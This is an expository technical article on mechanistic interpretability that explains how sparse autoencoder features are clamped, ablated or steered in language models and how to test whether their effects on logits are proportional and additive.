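# Testing linear versus non-linear effects of feature interventions on language model outputs

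## Features, logits and three meanings of "linear"

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The network represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, search these numbers for features, which are patterns that represent something a person can name, such as a landmark, a tone of voice or a bug in code. To find out what a feature does, they change it while the model is running and record how the scores for the next token change.

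The results would be easiest to use if the effects were linear. Doubling a change would then double its effect, and two changes made together would have the sum of their separate effects. A language model's design guarantees neither property, so experimenters have to test both. They also have to distinguish these properties from a better-known claim, also called linearity, that models store concepts as directions.

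### From text to logits

Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) breaks one step of text generation into stages. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector called its embedding. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

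Each part adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the previous layers. Whatever layer 3 added is still in the total at layer 20, unless a layer in between has added its negative. The state of the stream at one layer and one token is called an activation, and the experiments change these activations.

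Each layer adds its output to the residual stream vector, which is one reason to hope for linear behaviour. But attention weights come from a non-linear function, MLPs apply another to their inputs, and a normalisation step rescales the vector by its own size before each part uses it. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLPs and ignored normalisation. These simplifications, which they acknowledge, made the mathematics tractable but removed much of what could make effects non-linear in a full-sized model.

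After the last layer the model multiplies the last token's vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the logit of a token $y$ after a text $x$ is the dot product of a context vector $\lambda(x)$ and a vector $\gamma(y)$ that belongs to the token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

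$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')}}$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, and the log of that ratio is exactly the difference between the tokens' logits.

Softmax is strongly non-linear. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with equal logits. If changing a feature raises the logit difference to 2, and doubling the change raises it to 4, the effect on the logits is proportional, but the probability of the favoured token goes from 50% to 88% to 98%. A claim of linearity therefore means little without a stated scale, and logits are the natural choice because they are the last quantity before the softmax.

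### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A single entry of an activation rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to separate an activation into these features.

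Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a mid-sized production model of the AI company Anthropic. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns the activation into a much longer list of feature strengths and replaces negative values with zero. A penalty during training pushes most of the other strengths to zero as well. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a fixed vector, the feature's decoder direction, and adds up the products. With $h$ for the activation, $z_i$ for the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ for its decoder direction, $b$ for a constant vector and $e$ for whatever the SAE fails to capture,

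$$h = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i + e$$

Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that changes from token to token. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them had a strength above zero on a given token.

The error $e$ is substantial. The three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the error could hold up to 35%. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports that a linear function of the activation predicts much of the error's direction and size, so the SAE is missing something systematic. It also cites a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. An intervention on one feature should therefore preserve the error.

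The best-known demonstration of such a change involves the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues clamped it (held its strength at a chosen value) at ten times its highest observed strength, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but it doesn't show whether clamping at five times the maximum would have had half the effect, or how clamping a second feature as well would have affected the result.

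### Three claims under one word

Researchers call a feature or its effects "linear" in at least three senses:

1. Direction: the model represents the concept as a direction in its activations.
2. Proportionality: the output moves in proportion to the change in the feature's strength.
3. Additivity: the joint effect of changing several features equals the sum of their separate effects.

The claim about direction is the famous one, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found five papers up to 2022 that used the phrase and 612 by December 2025. Its meaning is still unsettled; *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is "not one hypothesis but a family". The strong version, that models represent all their features as directions, looks false. The survey's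 counterexamples include the days of the week and the months of the year, which lie on circles according to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). The weak version is only that models represent some features this way. Lee and colleagues fairly complain that it is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some".

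Their remedy is to tie each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data. A small model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to recover a concept from an activation. Probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99% accuracy, which showed that the information was on a direction. Probes that described the same stones as black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, and that result had looked like evidence against a linear representation.

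Much of the confusion between the three claims probably comes from the definition. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), acknowledged that his team's earlier wording had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second idea deeper and divides it into "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". The first means that the vector for two concepts is the sum of the vectors for each, and the second that a more intense concept has a longer vector. Both resemble additivity and proportionality, but they describe the activation, and how the rest of the model uses those vectors is a separate question. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between how a representation forms and how it is used, and call the two claims "logically distinct". A probe can find a clean direction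 for a concept even if no later layer uses it.

Braun lists properties that people may have in mind when they call a feature a linear direction, ranging from correlation in some contexts to a full decomposition into independent parts. One of them, "scalability", is weaker than proportionality. It requires only that the expressed feature keeps increasing as the vector gets longer, and Braun warns that the increase may level off. A curve that rises and then flattens is scalable while it rises, but it is not proportional. Even if the effect follows a straight line on one prompt, the slope may differ on another.

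Proportionality and additivity also do not imply each other. Suppose two features have strengths $p$ and $q$. If the output is $p \times q$, it is exactly proportional to $p$ for any fixed $q$, and to $q$ for any fixed $p$, but the effects do not add, because the size of each feature's effect depends on the strength of the other. A straight-line response to each feature separately is therefore no evidence that their effects will add. If the output is $p^2 + q^2$, the effects add exactly, but neither is proportional to its feature's strength.

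Almost any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range, so a small change to a feature will tend to have nearly proportional and nearly additive effects in any model. Claims of proportionality or additivity are therefore meaningful only for a stated range of strengths. Ten times a feature's observed maximum is far outside the range where smoothness alone would make the effects nearly linear.

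### An additive decoder does not make effects additive

In the SAE's equation the activation is a plain sum. If an experimenter raises the strength of feature 1 by $s$ and that of feature 2 by $t$, the new activation is

$$h' = h + s\,d_1 + t\,d_2$$

The joint change is exactly the sum of the changes from feature 1 and feature 2. This holds by construction for any SAE with a linear decoder, regardless of the SAE's quality, so it is not a finding about the model.

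The output is a function of this activation, $g(h)$, where $g$ stands for everything the model does from that layer up to the logits. If $g$ were affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, then feature 1 would change the output by $s$ times a fixed number, feature 2 by $t$ times another, and both together by the sum of the two changes, so proportionality and additivity would both hold. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) state the additive part as a formal result: if the rest of the computation is affine over the activations under test, the best additive model leaves nothing unexplained. Any remainder is therefore a sign that the computation is not affine over those activations. The lack of a remainder does not show that it is affine, because two features can each have a curved effect without interacting,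 as in the example of $p^2 + q^2$.

In a real transformer $g$ is not affine. Part of a feature's effect reaches the unembedding directly through the residual stream, and that part is linear apart from the final normalisation. The rest passes through the attention and MLP parts of every later layer. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a feature's decoder direction fixes the immediate change to the activation but not how that change spreads through the later layers. They removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, as it processed many different texts, and few of the features moved the logits in a consistent direction.

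In statistics, an interaction is the part of a joint effect that the sum of the separate effects leaves out. For example, adding sugar to tea without stirring barely changes the first sip, and stirring plain tea doesn't change the taste at all, but doing both makes the tea sweet. Interactions can also come from redundancy. If two features both carry the information that a sentence has a plural subject, removing either one may barely matter because the other remains, while removing both may change the verb.

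### What depends on the sum

Researchers mostly measure features one at a time because the number of on/off combinations doubles with each added feature, reaching 65,536 for 16 features. They then use the individual results together, often without checking that the effects add.

Circuit diagrams, such as attribution graphs, draw features as nodes and influences as arrows, and readers naturally treat the arrows into a node as shares of a total. If two features matter only in combination, there is no fact about how much of the credit each deserves, and a diagram that gives each a share hides this. Joint explanations, which name a handful of features as the reason for an answer, have the same weakness. Interactions between features do practical harm in combined steering. A developer who wants replies that are both more formal and more cautious might take a direction that worked for each and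 add both to the activation at once, and the result may overshoot, cancel out or turn into something neither direction produced alone.

According to Ma and colleagues, an SAE can do well on the standard evaluations even when its features' effects fail to add. Those evaluations measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how sparse its features are and how easily people can interpret them. In a steering test on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, an additive model ranked combinations of features with a rank fidelity of 0.59, where 1 would be the true order. Adding terms for pairs of features raised that to 0.78. Additive models did far better in many of their other tests, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

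## How a feature is clamped and the logits are read

An experiment on a feature compares two runs of a model on the same text, one with the feature changed and one without. The effect is the difference between the two runs' logits. Researchers had edited activations in this way for years before SAEs existed, and in 2024 Templeton and colleagues described a version that clamps SAE features.

### One run, step by step

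Suppose the text is "Her flight landed in", and an SAE at a middle layer has a feature that represents France. An experimenter wants to know how much this feature increases the likelihood of "Paris" relative to "Rome" as the next token.

1. Run the model on the text up to the chosen layer and record the activation $h$ at the last token.
2. Pass $h$ through the SAE's encoder, which returns a strength for every feature. Say that the France feature has strength 2.
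3. Replace the 2 with a chosen value, such as 10, and leave all the other strengths alone.
4. Decode the edited list of strengths into a vector.
5. Add the SAE's error $e$ and put the result in the place of $h$.
6. Run the remaining layers as usual.
7. Read the logits for the next token and subtract the logits from an unchanged run.

The model's weights stay the same throughout, so the next run starts from an unedited model.

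Templeton and colleagues mostly read the text the model generated instead of its logits. When they clamped a feature for errors in code to a high value, Claude 3 Sonnet produced an error message for code without a bug. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output that correct code would have given. But generated text is hard to quantify, and once the clamped and unclamped runs produce different words, their later logits are no longer comparable because they follow different text. Tests of linearity therefore usually read the logits for one token after a fixed text.

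### Ablation, clamping and steering

Steps 2 to 5 look elaborate, but everything except the edited feature cancels. With $z_i$ for the feature's current strength and $d_i$ for its decoder direction, the three common interventions are

$$\text{clamping to } c:\quad h' = h + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

$$\text{ablation}:\quad h' = h - z_i\,d_i$$

$$\text{steering by } \alpha:\quad h' = h + \alpha\,d_i$$

Ablation is clamping with $c = 0$. Liu and Deng (2026) explain in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that setting the feature's strength to zero inside the SAE and decoding again is the same as subtracting $z_i d_i$ once from the residual stream. Steering doesn't need the encoder. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do research with SAEs, defines steering as adding the feature's decoder direction to the model's hidden state.

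If the feature is inactive, then $z_i = 0$, so clamping to 10 and steering by 10 have the same effect, and ablation does nothing. The interventions have different effects when the feature is already active, because clamping sets its final strength while steering adds a fixed amount. Suppose the France feature has strengths 0, 2 and 6 on three tokens. Clamping to 10 adds 10, 8 and 4 units, so the feature ends at 10 on all three. Steering by 10 adds 10 units on each, so it ends at 10, 12 and 16.

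The horizontal axis of the plot should show $c - z_i$, not $c$, because a proportional effect scales with the change in the feature's strength. When plotted against $c$, a perfectly proportional effect crosses zero at the feature's natural strength $z_i$, which differs from prompt to prompt. Averaging over prompts at a given $c$ therefore combines the effects of changes of different sizes.

Some researchers clamp along a direction without using an SAE. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, give the formula

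$$h' = h + \alpha v - u\,(u \cdot h)$$

where $v$ is the steering direction and $u$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The last term removes everything in $h$ that lies along the direction, including whatever other features put there. Suppose the France feature is off, but a feature for Europe has strength 5, both directions have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. The activation then has a component of 1.5 along the France direction. Clamping along the direction removes that 1.5, whereas clamping in the SAE leaves it alone because the encoder gave France a strength of zero.

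Bao and colleagues found no essential difference between clamping and adding in their tests, and they recommend adding because it is simpler and takes less compute. They wanted text that expresses a concept and still follows the user's instruction, and a small difference in dose could easily go unnoticed in such text. In a test of whether the effect is proportional to the dose, that difference would shift the points along the dose axis.

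There is one more trap in the phrase "set the strength to 10". If the experimenter passed the edited activation through the encoder again, the France feature would not necessarily come out at 10. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, the encoder computes a strength as $\max(0,\, w_i \cdot h + b_i)$, with a vector $w_i$ that is separate from $d_i$. After clamping an active feature, the new reading is

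$$\max\bigl(0,\; z_i + (c - z_i)\,(w_i \cdot d_i)\bigr)$$

For a positive $c$ different from $z_i$, this equals $c$ only if $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. The readings of other features also change if their encoder vectors overlap with $d_i$. A clamp value is best understood as the amount of a direction the experimenter has put into the activation.

### The baseline and the error term

Without step 5, the model receives the decoded vector as it is. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) use this encode, edit and decode procedure in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* to compare SAEs with other methods, and they note that the edited activation then contains the method's own error as well as the intended change.

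Write $\hat h = h - e$ for the SAE's reconstruction and $\Delta = c - z_i$ for the change in strength, with $g$ again for the rest of the model. Comparing the edited reconstruction with an ordinary run gives

$$g(\hat h + \Delta d_i) - g(h) = \bigl[g(\hat h + \Delta d_i) - g(\hat h)\bigr] + \bigl[g(\hat h) - g(h)\bigr]$$

Only the first bracket has anything to do with the feature. The second, which I'll call $R$

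The term $R$ comes from replacing the activation with its reconstruction, and it is present even if the feature doesn't change. A quick check is to clamp the feature to the strength it already has. This should have no effect, so any change in the logits is $R$.

This error can make additive effects look like an interaction. Suppose two features raise a logit difference by 0.5 and 0.4, their effects add exactly, and $R$ is −0.3. The experimenter measures 0.2 for one feature, 0.1 for the other and 0.6 for both. The separate measurements sum to 0.3, so the features seem to reinforce each other by 0.3, but only because the sum includes $R$ twice and the joint measurement includes it once.

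There are two good remedies. Hoang and colleagues compare two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without it, so both runs contain the same error. Templeton and colleagues keep the error term, as in step 5. Ma and colleagues also keep it, and they hold fixed every feature not under test, so retaining all the selected features reproduces the original activation exactly. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids the problem by adding the decoder direction directly to the activation, without a reconstruction.

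Both remedies change the activation by the same vector, $\Delta d_i$, but from different starting points. In a non-linear model, the same step can have a different effect from $\hat h$ than from $h$. Keeping the error is usually better because it measures the feature's effect in the model's actual state. Hoang and colleagues compare reconstructions to measure effects on logits, but keep the error when they measure accuracy on tasks. Running both on the same feature takes little extra work and would show whether the choice matters.

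Ablation also requires choosing a value to replace the activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an ordinary activation, and consider its average over a dataset a slightly more principled replacement. Zero is easier to defend for an SAE feature, because most features are zero on most tokens.

### Layer, tokens and units

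Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Hoang and colleagues edit Gemma-2-2B after layer 12, and the main experiments of Ma and colleagues use layers 21 to 24 of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The choice of layer affects the result of a linearity test because a later edit passes through fewer non-linear parts of the model before reaching the logits. After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. Near-additive effects at a late layer are therefore weak evidence that the same concept has near-additive effects at an early one.

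The experimenter also has to choose which tokens to edit. Templeton and colleagues clamp the feature at every token, while Ma and colleagues edit one token. Bao and colleagues compare steering a few prompt tokens with steering the whole sequence, including generated tokens, and report that whole-sequence steering can damage text quality. If the experimenter reads the logits for only a single next token, the model hasn't generated anything yet, so the choice is between editing the last token of the prompt and editing a larger part of it.

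Clamping a feature at twenty tokens makes twenty changes that attention in later layers can combine. Interactions between positions could then make the overall response non-linear even if the response to each change alone is linear. Clamping only at the last token avoids this, but it may miss much of the effect of a feature that normally acts earlier in the text, such as on a person's name when a later word refers to that person.

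Raw strength is a poor unit for comparing features because it depends on the length of the decoder direction $d_i$. Doubling that length and halving the strength $z_i$ leaves the activation unchanged. Templeton and colleagues scale their directions to length 1 and give clamp values as multiples of the highest strength the feature reached on the SAE's training data. They typically tried values from −10 to 10. At around ±100, the model usually broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely.

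This unit makes it easy to see whether a dose is within the range that occurs in real text. Most of their interesting results needed doses outside that range. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas in ordinary text several related features are active together. Negative doses are always outside the natural range, since the encoder never returns a strength below zero. A weakness of the unit is that the maximum comes from a single extreme token, and adding more text to the sample can raise it but never lower it.

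Bhalla and colleagues set the chosen feature to $\alpha$ times the largest strength of any feature in the current activation, because a fixed constant can have very different effects on different tokens and prompts. With $\alpha$ above 1, the chosen feature is always the strongest. This is sensible for controlling a model, but it makes a dose-response curve hard to interpret, because the same $\alpha$ corresponds to a different change on each prompt. To compare methods, they measure the normalised distance between the original and the edited activation. A careful experiment can record the raw change, the multiple of the maximum, and the size of the change relative to the activation.

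### Which number to read

A run produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the experimenter has to reduce them to something that fits on a graph. The obvious choice is the logit of the target token, but logits have no fixed zero. If $\ell_y$ is the logit of token $y$ and a feature adds the same amount $k$ to every logit, then

$$\frac{e^{\ell_y + k}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\ell_{y'} + k}} = \frac{e^k\, e^{\ell_y}}{e^k \sum_{y'} e^{\ell_{y'}}} = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\ell_{y'}}}$$

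If clamping a feature adds the same constant $k$ to every logit, the model's output probabilities don't change. A graph of a single raw logit would still show an effect of $k$. Taking the difference between two logits cancels the $k$.

The table compares the usual readouts in an ideal case, where every logit moves in exact proportion to the dose.

| Readout | Shape of the curve in the ideal case | Main drawback |
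|---|---|---|
| Logit of one token | Straight | Includes shifts that all tokens share |
| Logit difference | Straight | Can rise because the rival falls |
| Mean logit of a word list, minus the mean of a comparison list | Straight | Can hide words that move in opposite directions |
| Log-probability | Bends downward | Depends on every other token |
| Probability | Curved, often S-shaped | Depends heavily on the starting point |
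| KL divergence | Grows roughly with the square of a small dose | Has no direction |

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when readouts disagree. Their guide is about activation patching, in which an experimenter copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, but clamping raises the same question of what to read. They prefer the logit difference because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream and because the choice of rival token removes effects that the experimenter doesn't care about. For example, the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" cancels out anything that makes all names more likely.

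They also warn that the logit difference can give false positives. An intervention that only damages the model tends to flatten its predictions. If the rival token started with the higher logit, flattening lowers that logit and raises the logit difference, even though the intervention added no information about the target. Plotting the two logits separately shows when this has happened, preferably after subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary from each.

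Heimersheim and Nanda write that, in their experience, most patching effects are linear and additive in the logits. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but it does not come from a controlled test, and they acknowledge exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on the current logit difference.

The curvature of softmax can also change how important a part of the model looks. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used patching experiments on GPT-2 XL to measure how much the last token of a sentence's subject matters when the model recalls a fact, and scored the same experiments by probability and by logit difference. In one version of the experiment, the relative effect at that token was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. In another, it was 1.74 and 0.77.

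*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both logits and probabilities. Logits can reveal that a component pushes an answer down even when the answer's probability is already close to zero and barely changes. Probabilities make it easier to compare models whose logits have different scales, and to separate a change in the chosen tokens from a shift across the whole vocabulary.

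The log-probability of a token is its logit minus the log of the softmax denominator, $\log \sum_{y'} e^{\ell_{y'}}$. This second term is nonlinear even if every logit changes linearly with the clamped value. Once the target token's probability is close to 1, its log-probability can barely increase, while its logit can keep rising. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities avoids this problem because it equals the difference between their logits.

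KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{P'(y)}$$

The KL divergence between $P$, the distribution without the intervention, and $P'$, the distribution with it, is a good way to detect whether an intervention did anything at all, including things the experimenter hadn't thought to look for. But it is a bad test of proportionality because, for small changes, it is about half the variance of the logit changes under $P$. If doubling the intervention exactly doubles the logit changes, the divergence roughly quadruples.

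Some features have no single target token. For a feature that represents formality, an experimenter might average the logits of a list of formal words and subtract the average for a list of informal ones. If each logit changes linearly with the intervention, so does this difference, and the subtraction removes any shift shared by all the words. The average is a fair measure of how a feature moves a group of words, but it is a poor guide to what the model will write because it gives unlikely words as much weight as likely ones. For example, if a list has two words with logits 5 and 0, and a feature adds 2 to the logit of the unlikely word only, the mean logit rises by 1, but the odds of getting any word from the list rise by only about 4%.

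Before the softmax, Gemma-2 passes its logits through a "soft cap", a curve that limits how large they can get. Hoang and colleagues read the logits before the cap, which keeps its curvature out of the results. However, the difference between two of these logits no longer equals the log of the ratio of the tokens' final probabilities.

### A worked example on the direct path

If one ignores normalisation, simple arithmetic predicts the part of a feature's effect that reaches the unembedding directly. For the logit of token $y$ it is

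$$\Delta \ell_y = (c - z_i)\; d_i \cdot \gamma(y)$$

where $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding vector of that token. Suppose that $d_i \cdot \gamma(y)$ is 0.1 for "Paris" and 0.02 for "Rome", so that each unit of the France feature adds 0.1 and 0.02 to their logits. Clamping the feature from 2 to 10 is a change of 8 units. The logit of "Paris" rises by 0.8 and that of "Rome" by 0.16, so the logit difference rises by 0.64. The odds of "Paris" against "Rome" are multiplied by $e^{0.64}$, or about 1.9. If the two were equally likely before, "Paris" now has about 65% of their combined probability.

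Steering by 10 would add 10 units instead of 8, raise the logit difference by 0.8 and multiply the odds by about 2.2. Ablation would remove 2 units, lower the difference by 0.16 and multiply the odds by about 0.85. If the feature also added 0.05 per unit to every logit in the vocabulary, clamping to 10 would raise the "Paris" logit by 1.2 instead of 0.8, but the logit difference would still rise by 0.64 and the odds by a factor of 1.9.

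Normalisation makes even this path non-linear. A large enough intervention lengthens the final vector, so normalisation scales it down more and each further unit of the intervention changes the logits less. Liu and Deng avoid this by normalising the decoder direction on its own, which is enough to rank the tokens a feature favours but does not give the exact change in logits on a particular prompt.

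They also tested whether these rankings identify tokens that the feature affects. They selected features whose top-ranked tokens were mostly variants of one word, which was about a quarter of the features in their two Gemma-2 models. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they ablated 100 of these features per layer, each on the prompt where it was strongest, and measured the change in its top token's logit. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across the tests, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of matched size. The direct path evidently predicts well which token's logit will change. The test is less informative about how the logit will change, because it used the absolute size of the change, one intervention strength and the most favourable prompt for each feature.

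The later layers can add to the direct effect or counteract it. An MLP might respond to the France direction by raising the "Paris" logit further, and an attention head might start copying from a different word. Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when an experimenter disables the usual ones, and cite a study in which these backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. If that happened here, ablating the France feature would lower the logit difference by only about 0.05, and the feature would look a third as important as its direct contribution of 0.16 suggests.

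Subtracting the predicted direct effect from the total measured effect gives a rough estimate of what the later layers contributed. If clamping to 10 raised the logit difference by 1.5, about 0.86 of that would have come through the later layers. Apart from normalisation, the direct effect per unit of feature activation is the same on every prompt, but the later layers' contribution depends on the other words in the text and on how far the feature has moved.

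## Changing one feature: strength and context

Varying a feature's strength on a fixed prompt gives a dose-response curve. Repeating the measurement on many prompts shows whether the curve's slope depends on the prompt.

### Measuring a dose-response curve

A sensible set of clamp values covers the feature's natural range, from zero to its observed maximum, and extends well past both ends. For example, it could include 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 times the maximum, then 1½, 2, 5 and 10 times, and −½, −1 and −2 times. Values within the range show how the feature acts in ordinary text, but steering often needs values outside it.

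If changing the feature's strength by $\Delta$ changes a logit difference by $y$, a proportional effect has the form $y = a\Delta$, where $a$ is constant. This line has zero intercept because leaving the feature unchanged has no effect. If a fit with a free intercept gives a value well away from zero, either the relationship is non-linear or the comparison includes the SAE's reconstruction error.

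The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, is too forgiving here. If $y$ were exactly $\Delta^2$ at many evenly spaced doses from 0 to 1, the best straight line would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.94. It is better to add curved terms and test whether they differ from zero:

$$y = a\Delta + b\Delta^2 + c\Delta^3$$

The squared term captures a curve that bends one way, and the cubic term captures one that flattens or steepens at both ends. A fit that stops at the squared term can miss a large departure from the line. Suppose the France feature's effect were $y = 2\tanh(\Delta/25)$, which starts with a slope of 0.08 and levels off at 2 and −2. With doses placed symmetrically around zero, the squared term's coefficient $b$ is exactly zero. Yet at a change of 40 units the effect is 1.84, while the initial slope predicts 3.2.

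Repeating a run gives the same logits apart from rounding, so uncertainty has to be estimated from the variation between prompts. An experimenter can fit the curve separately on each of 100 prompts and check whether $b$ and $c$ have a consistent sign and size. With enough prompts, even a negligible bend becomes statistically significant, so it is more useful to report the range over which a straight line is accurate enough. In the tanh example, the effect stays within 10% of the initial line for changes of up to about 14 units.

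Rounding limits how small a useful dose can be. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format with two to three significant digits. A logit near 20 can then only change in increments of 0.125, so as a very small dose is increased, it may seem to have no effect and then a sudden one. Computing the last steps in higher precision helps.

### Straight logits, curved probabilities

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived the shape of dose-response curves in a simplified language model. The model has no layers between the edited vector and the output. Each context $c$ has its own freely trainable vector $h_c$, which is multiplied by a matrix $W$ to give the logits. Concepts are non-overlapping sets of tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. Taimeskhanov et al. acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

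The steering vector $v$ is the average vector of contexts that express the target concept minus the average vector of contexts that don't. Steering with strength $\alpha$ gives the logits

$$W(h_c + \alpha v) = W h_c + \alpha\, W v$$

Every logit is therefore a straight line in $\alpha$. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, the slope for a token $z$ is $M(z)$ plus a constant that all tokens share. $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability after contexts with the concept minus its average log-probability after contexts without it. The constant cancels in the softmax, which leaves

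$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Differentiating the log of this expression shows why most probabilities rise and then fall:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \bar M(\alpha)$$

Here $\bar M(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high $M$, so this average keeps rising. A token gains probability while its $M is above the average and loses probability once the average exceeds it. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ gain throughout, and only those with the lowest lose throughout. Tokens outside the target concept have a lower $M$ than those in it, so they peak earlier.

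A made-up example with three tokens shows the pattern. The target concept is joy, and $M$ is 0 for "the", 2 for "happy" and 3 for "ecstatic". The entries are probabilities in per cent.

| Strength $\alpha$ | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| 2 | 9 | 50 | 41 | 91 |
| 3 | under 1 | 31 | 69 | over 99 |
| 4 | under 1 | 14 | 86 | over 99 |

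The logit difference between "happy" and "the" rises by exactly 2 at every step, while the probability of "happy" climbs to 50% and then drops to 14%. A rise and fall in a token's probability is therefore not evidence against a proportional effect.

The total probability of the two joy words follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-L})$, where $L$ is the log-odds of the concept against all other tokens. $L$ always rises with $\alpha$, because every joy word has a higher $M$ than every other token. The curve is steep when the odds are near even and flat once the concept has nearly all the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the general version and write it as a tanh curve with a stretched horizontal axis. They also show that the model's average prediction error grows with the square of $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is near zero, whether positive or negative.

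In this model, the slope of a logit difference is the same in every context, but the steering strength at which a token's probability peaks still varies because contexts start from different probabilities. A difference in the best steering strength between prompts therefore does not by itself show that the feature interacts with the context.

### Large strengths in real transformers

The straight logits are an assumption of the simplified model, so the theory can't show that real logits are straight. For a real transformer, the paper writes the logits after steering at a middle layer as

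$$\mathrm{LN}\bigl(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\bigr)\, W^\top$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the final normalisation and $R(\alpha)$ is everything the later layers add. Those layers normalise their inputs, so $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded while $\alpha v$ grows without limit. At very large strengths the steering vector swamps the rest, and the logits approach $\mathrm{LN}(v)W^\top$, or $\mathrm{LN}(-v)W^\top$ for negative strengths. They no longer depend on the prompt. This probably explains why Claude 3 Sonnet could repeat a single token when Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature at around 100 times its maximum. It also means that every logit difference must level off in both directions, so no effect in such a model is proportional over all strengths.

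Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics, and built most of the vectors from 500 texts that express the concept and 500 that the model wrote from an empty prompt. They found the rise and fall in token probabilities throughout. The models' prediction error on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength and flat at large strengths, as the theory predicts.

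Their plots track the eight most likely tokens at a strength of 200, which must have gained probability at some point, so the plots are weak evidence about how a typical token behaves. The plots also show probabilities rather than logits. Logits that change non-linearly with strength can produce the same rise and fall in probability, so the tests don't establish that the logits were linear at moderate strengths.

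The S-shape held less reliably. For each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether the concept was present. The curves were S-shaped more often than not. They were cleaner for joy than for lying, and least clean when steering was applied at an early layer. Some rose, dipped and rose again. In one such curve, from steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction removed most of that rise. An odd bend in a dose-response curve can therefore come from the measurement. Measuring a logit difference avoids this particular problem because it doesn't require a judge.

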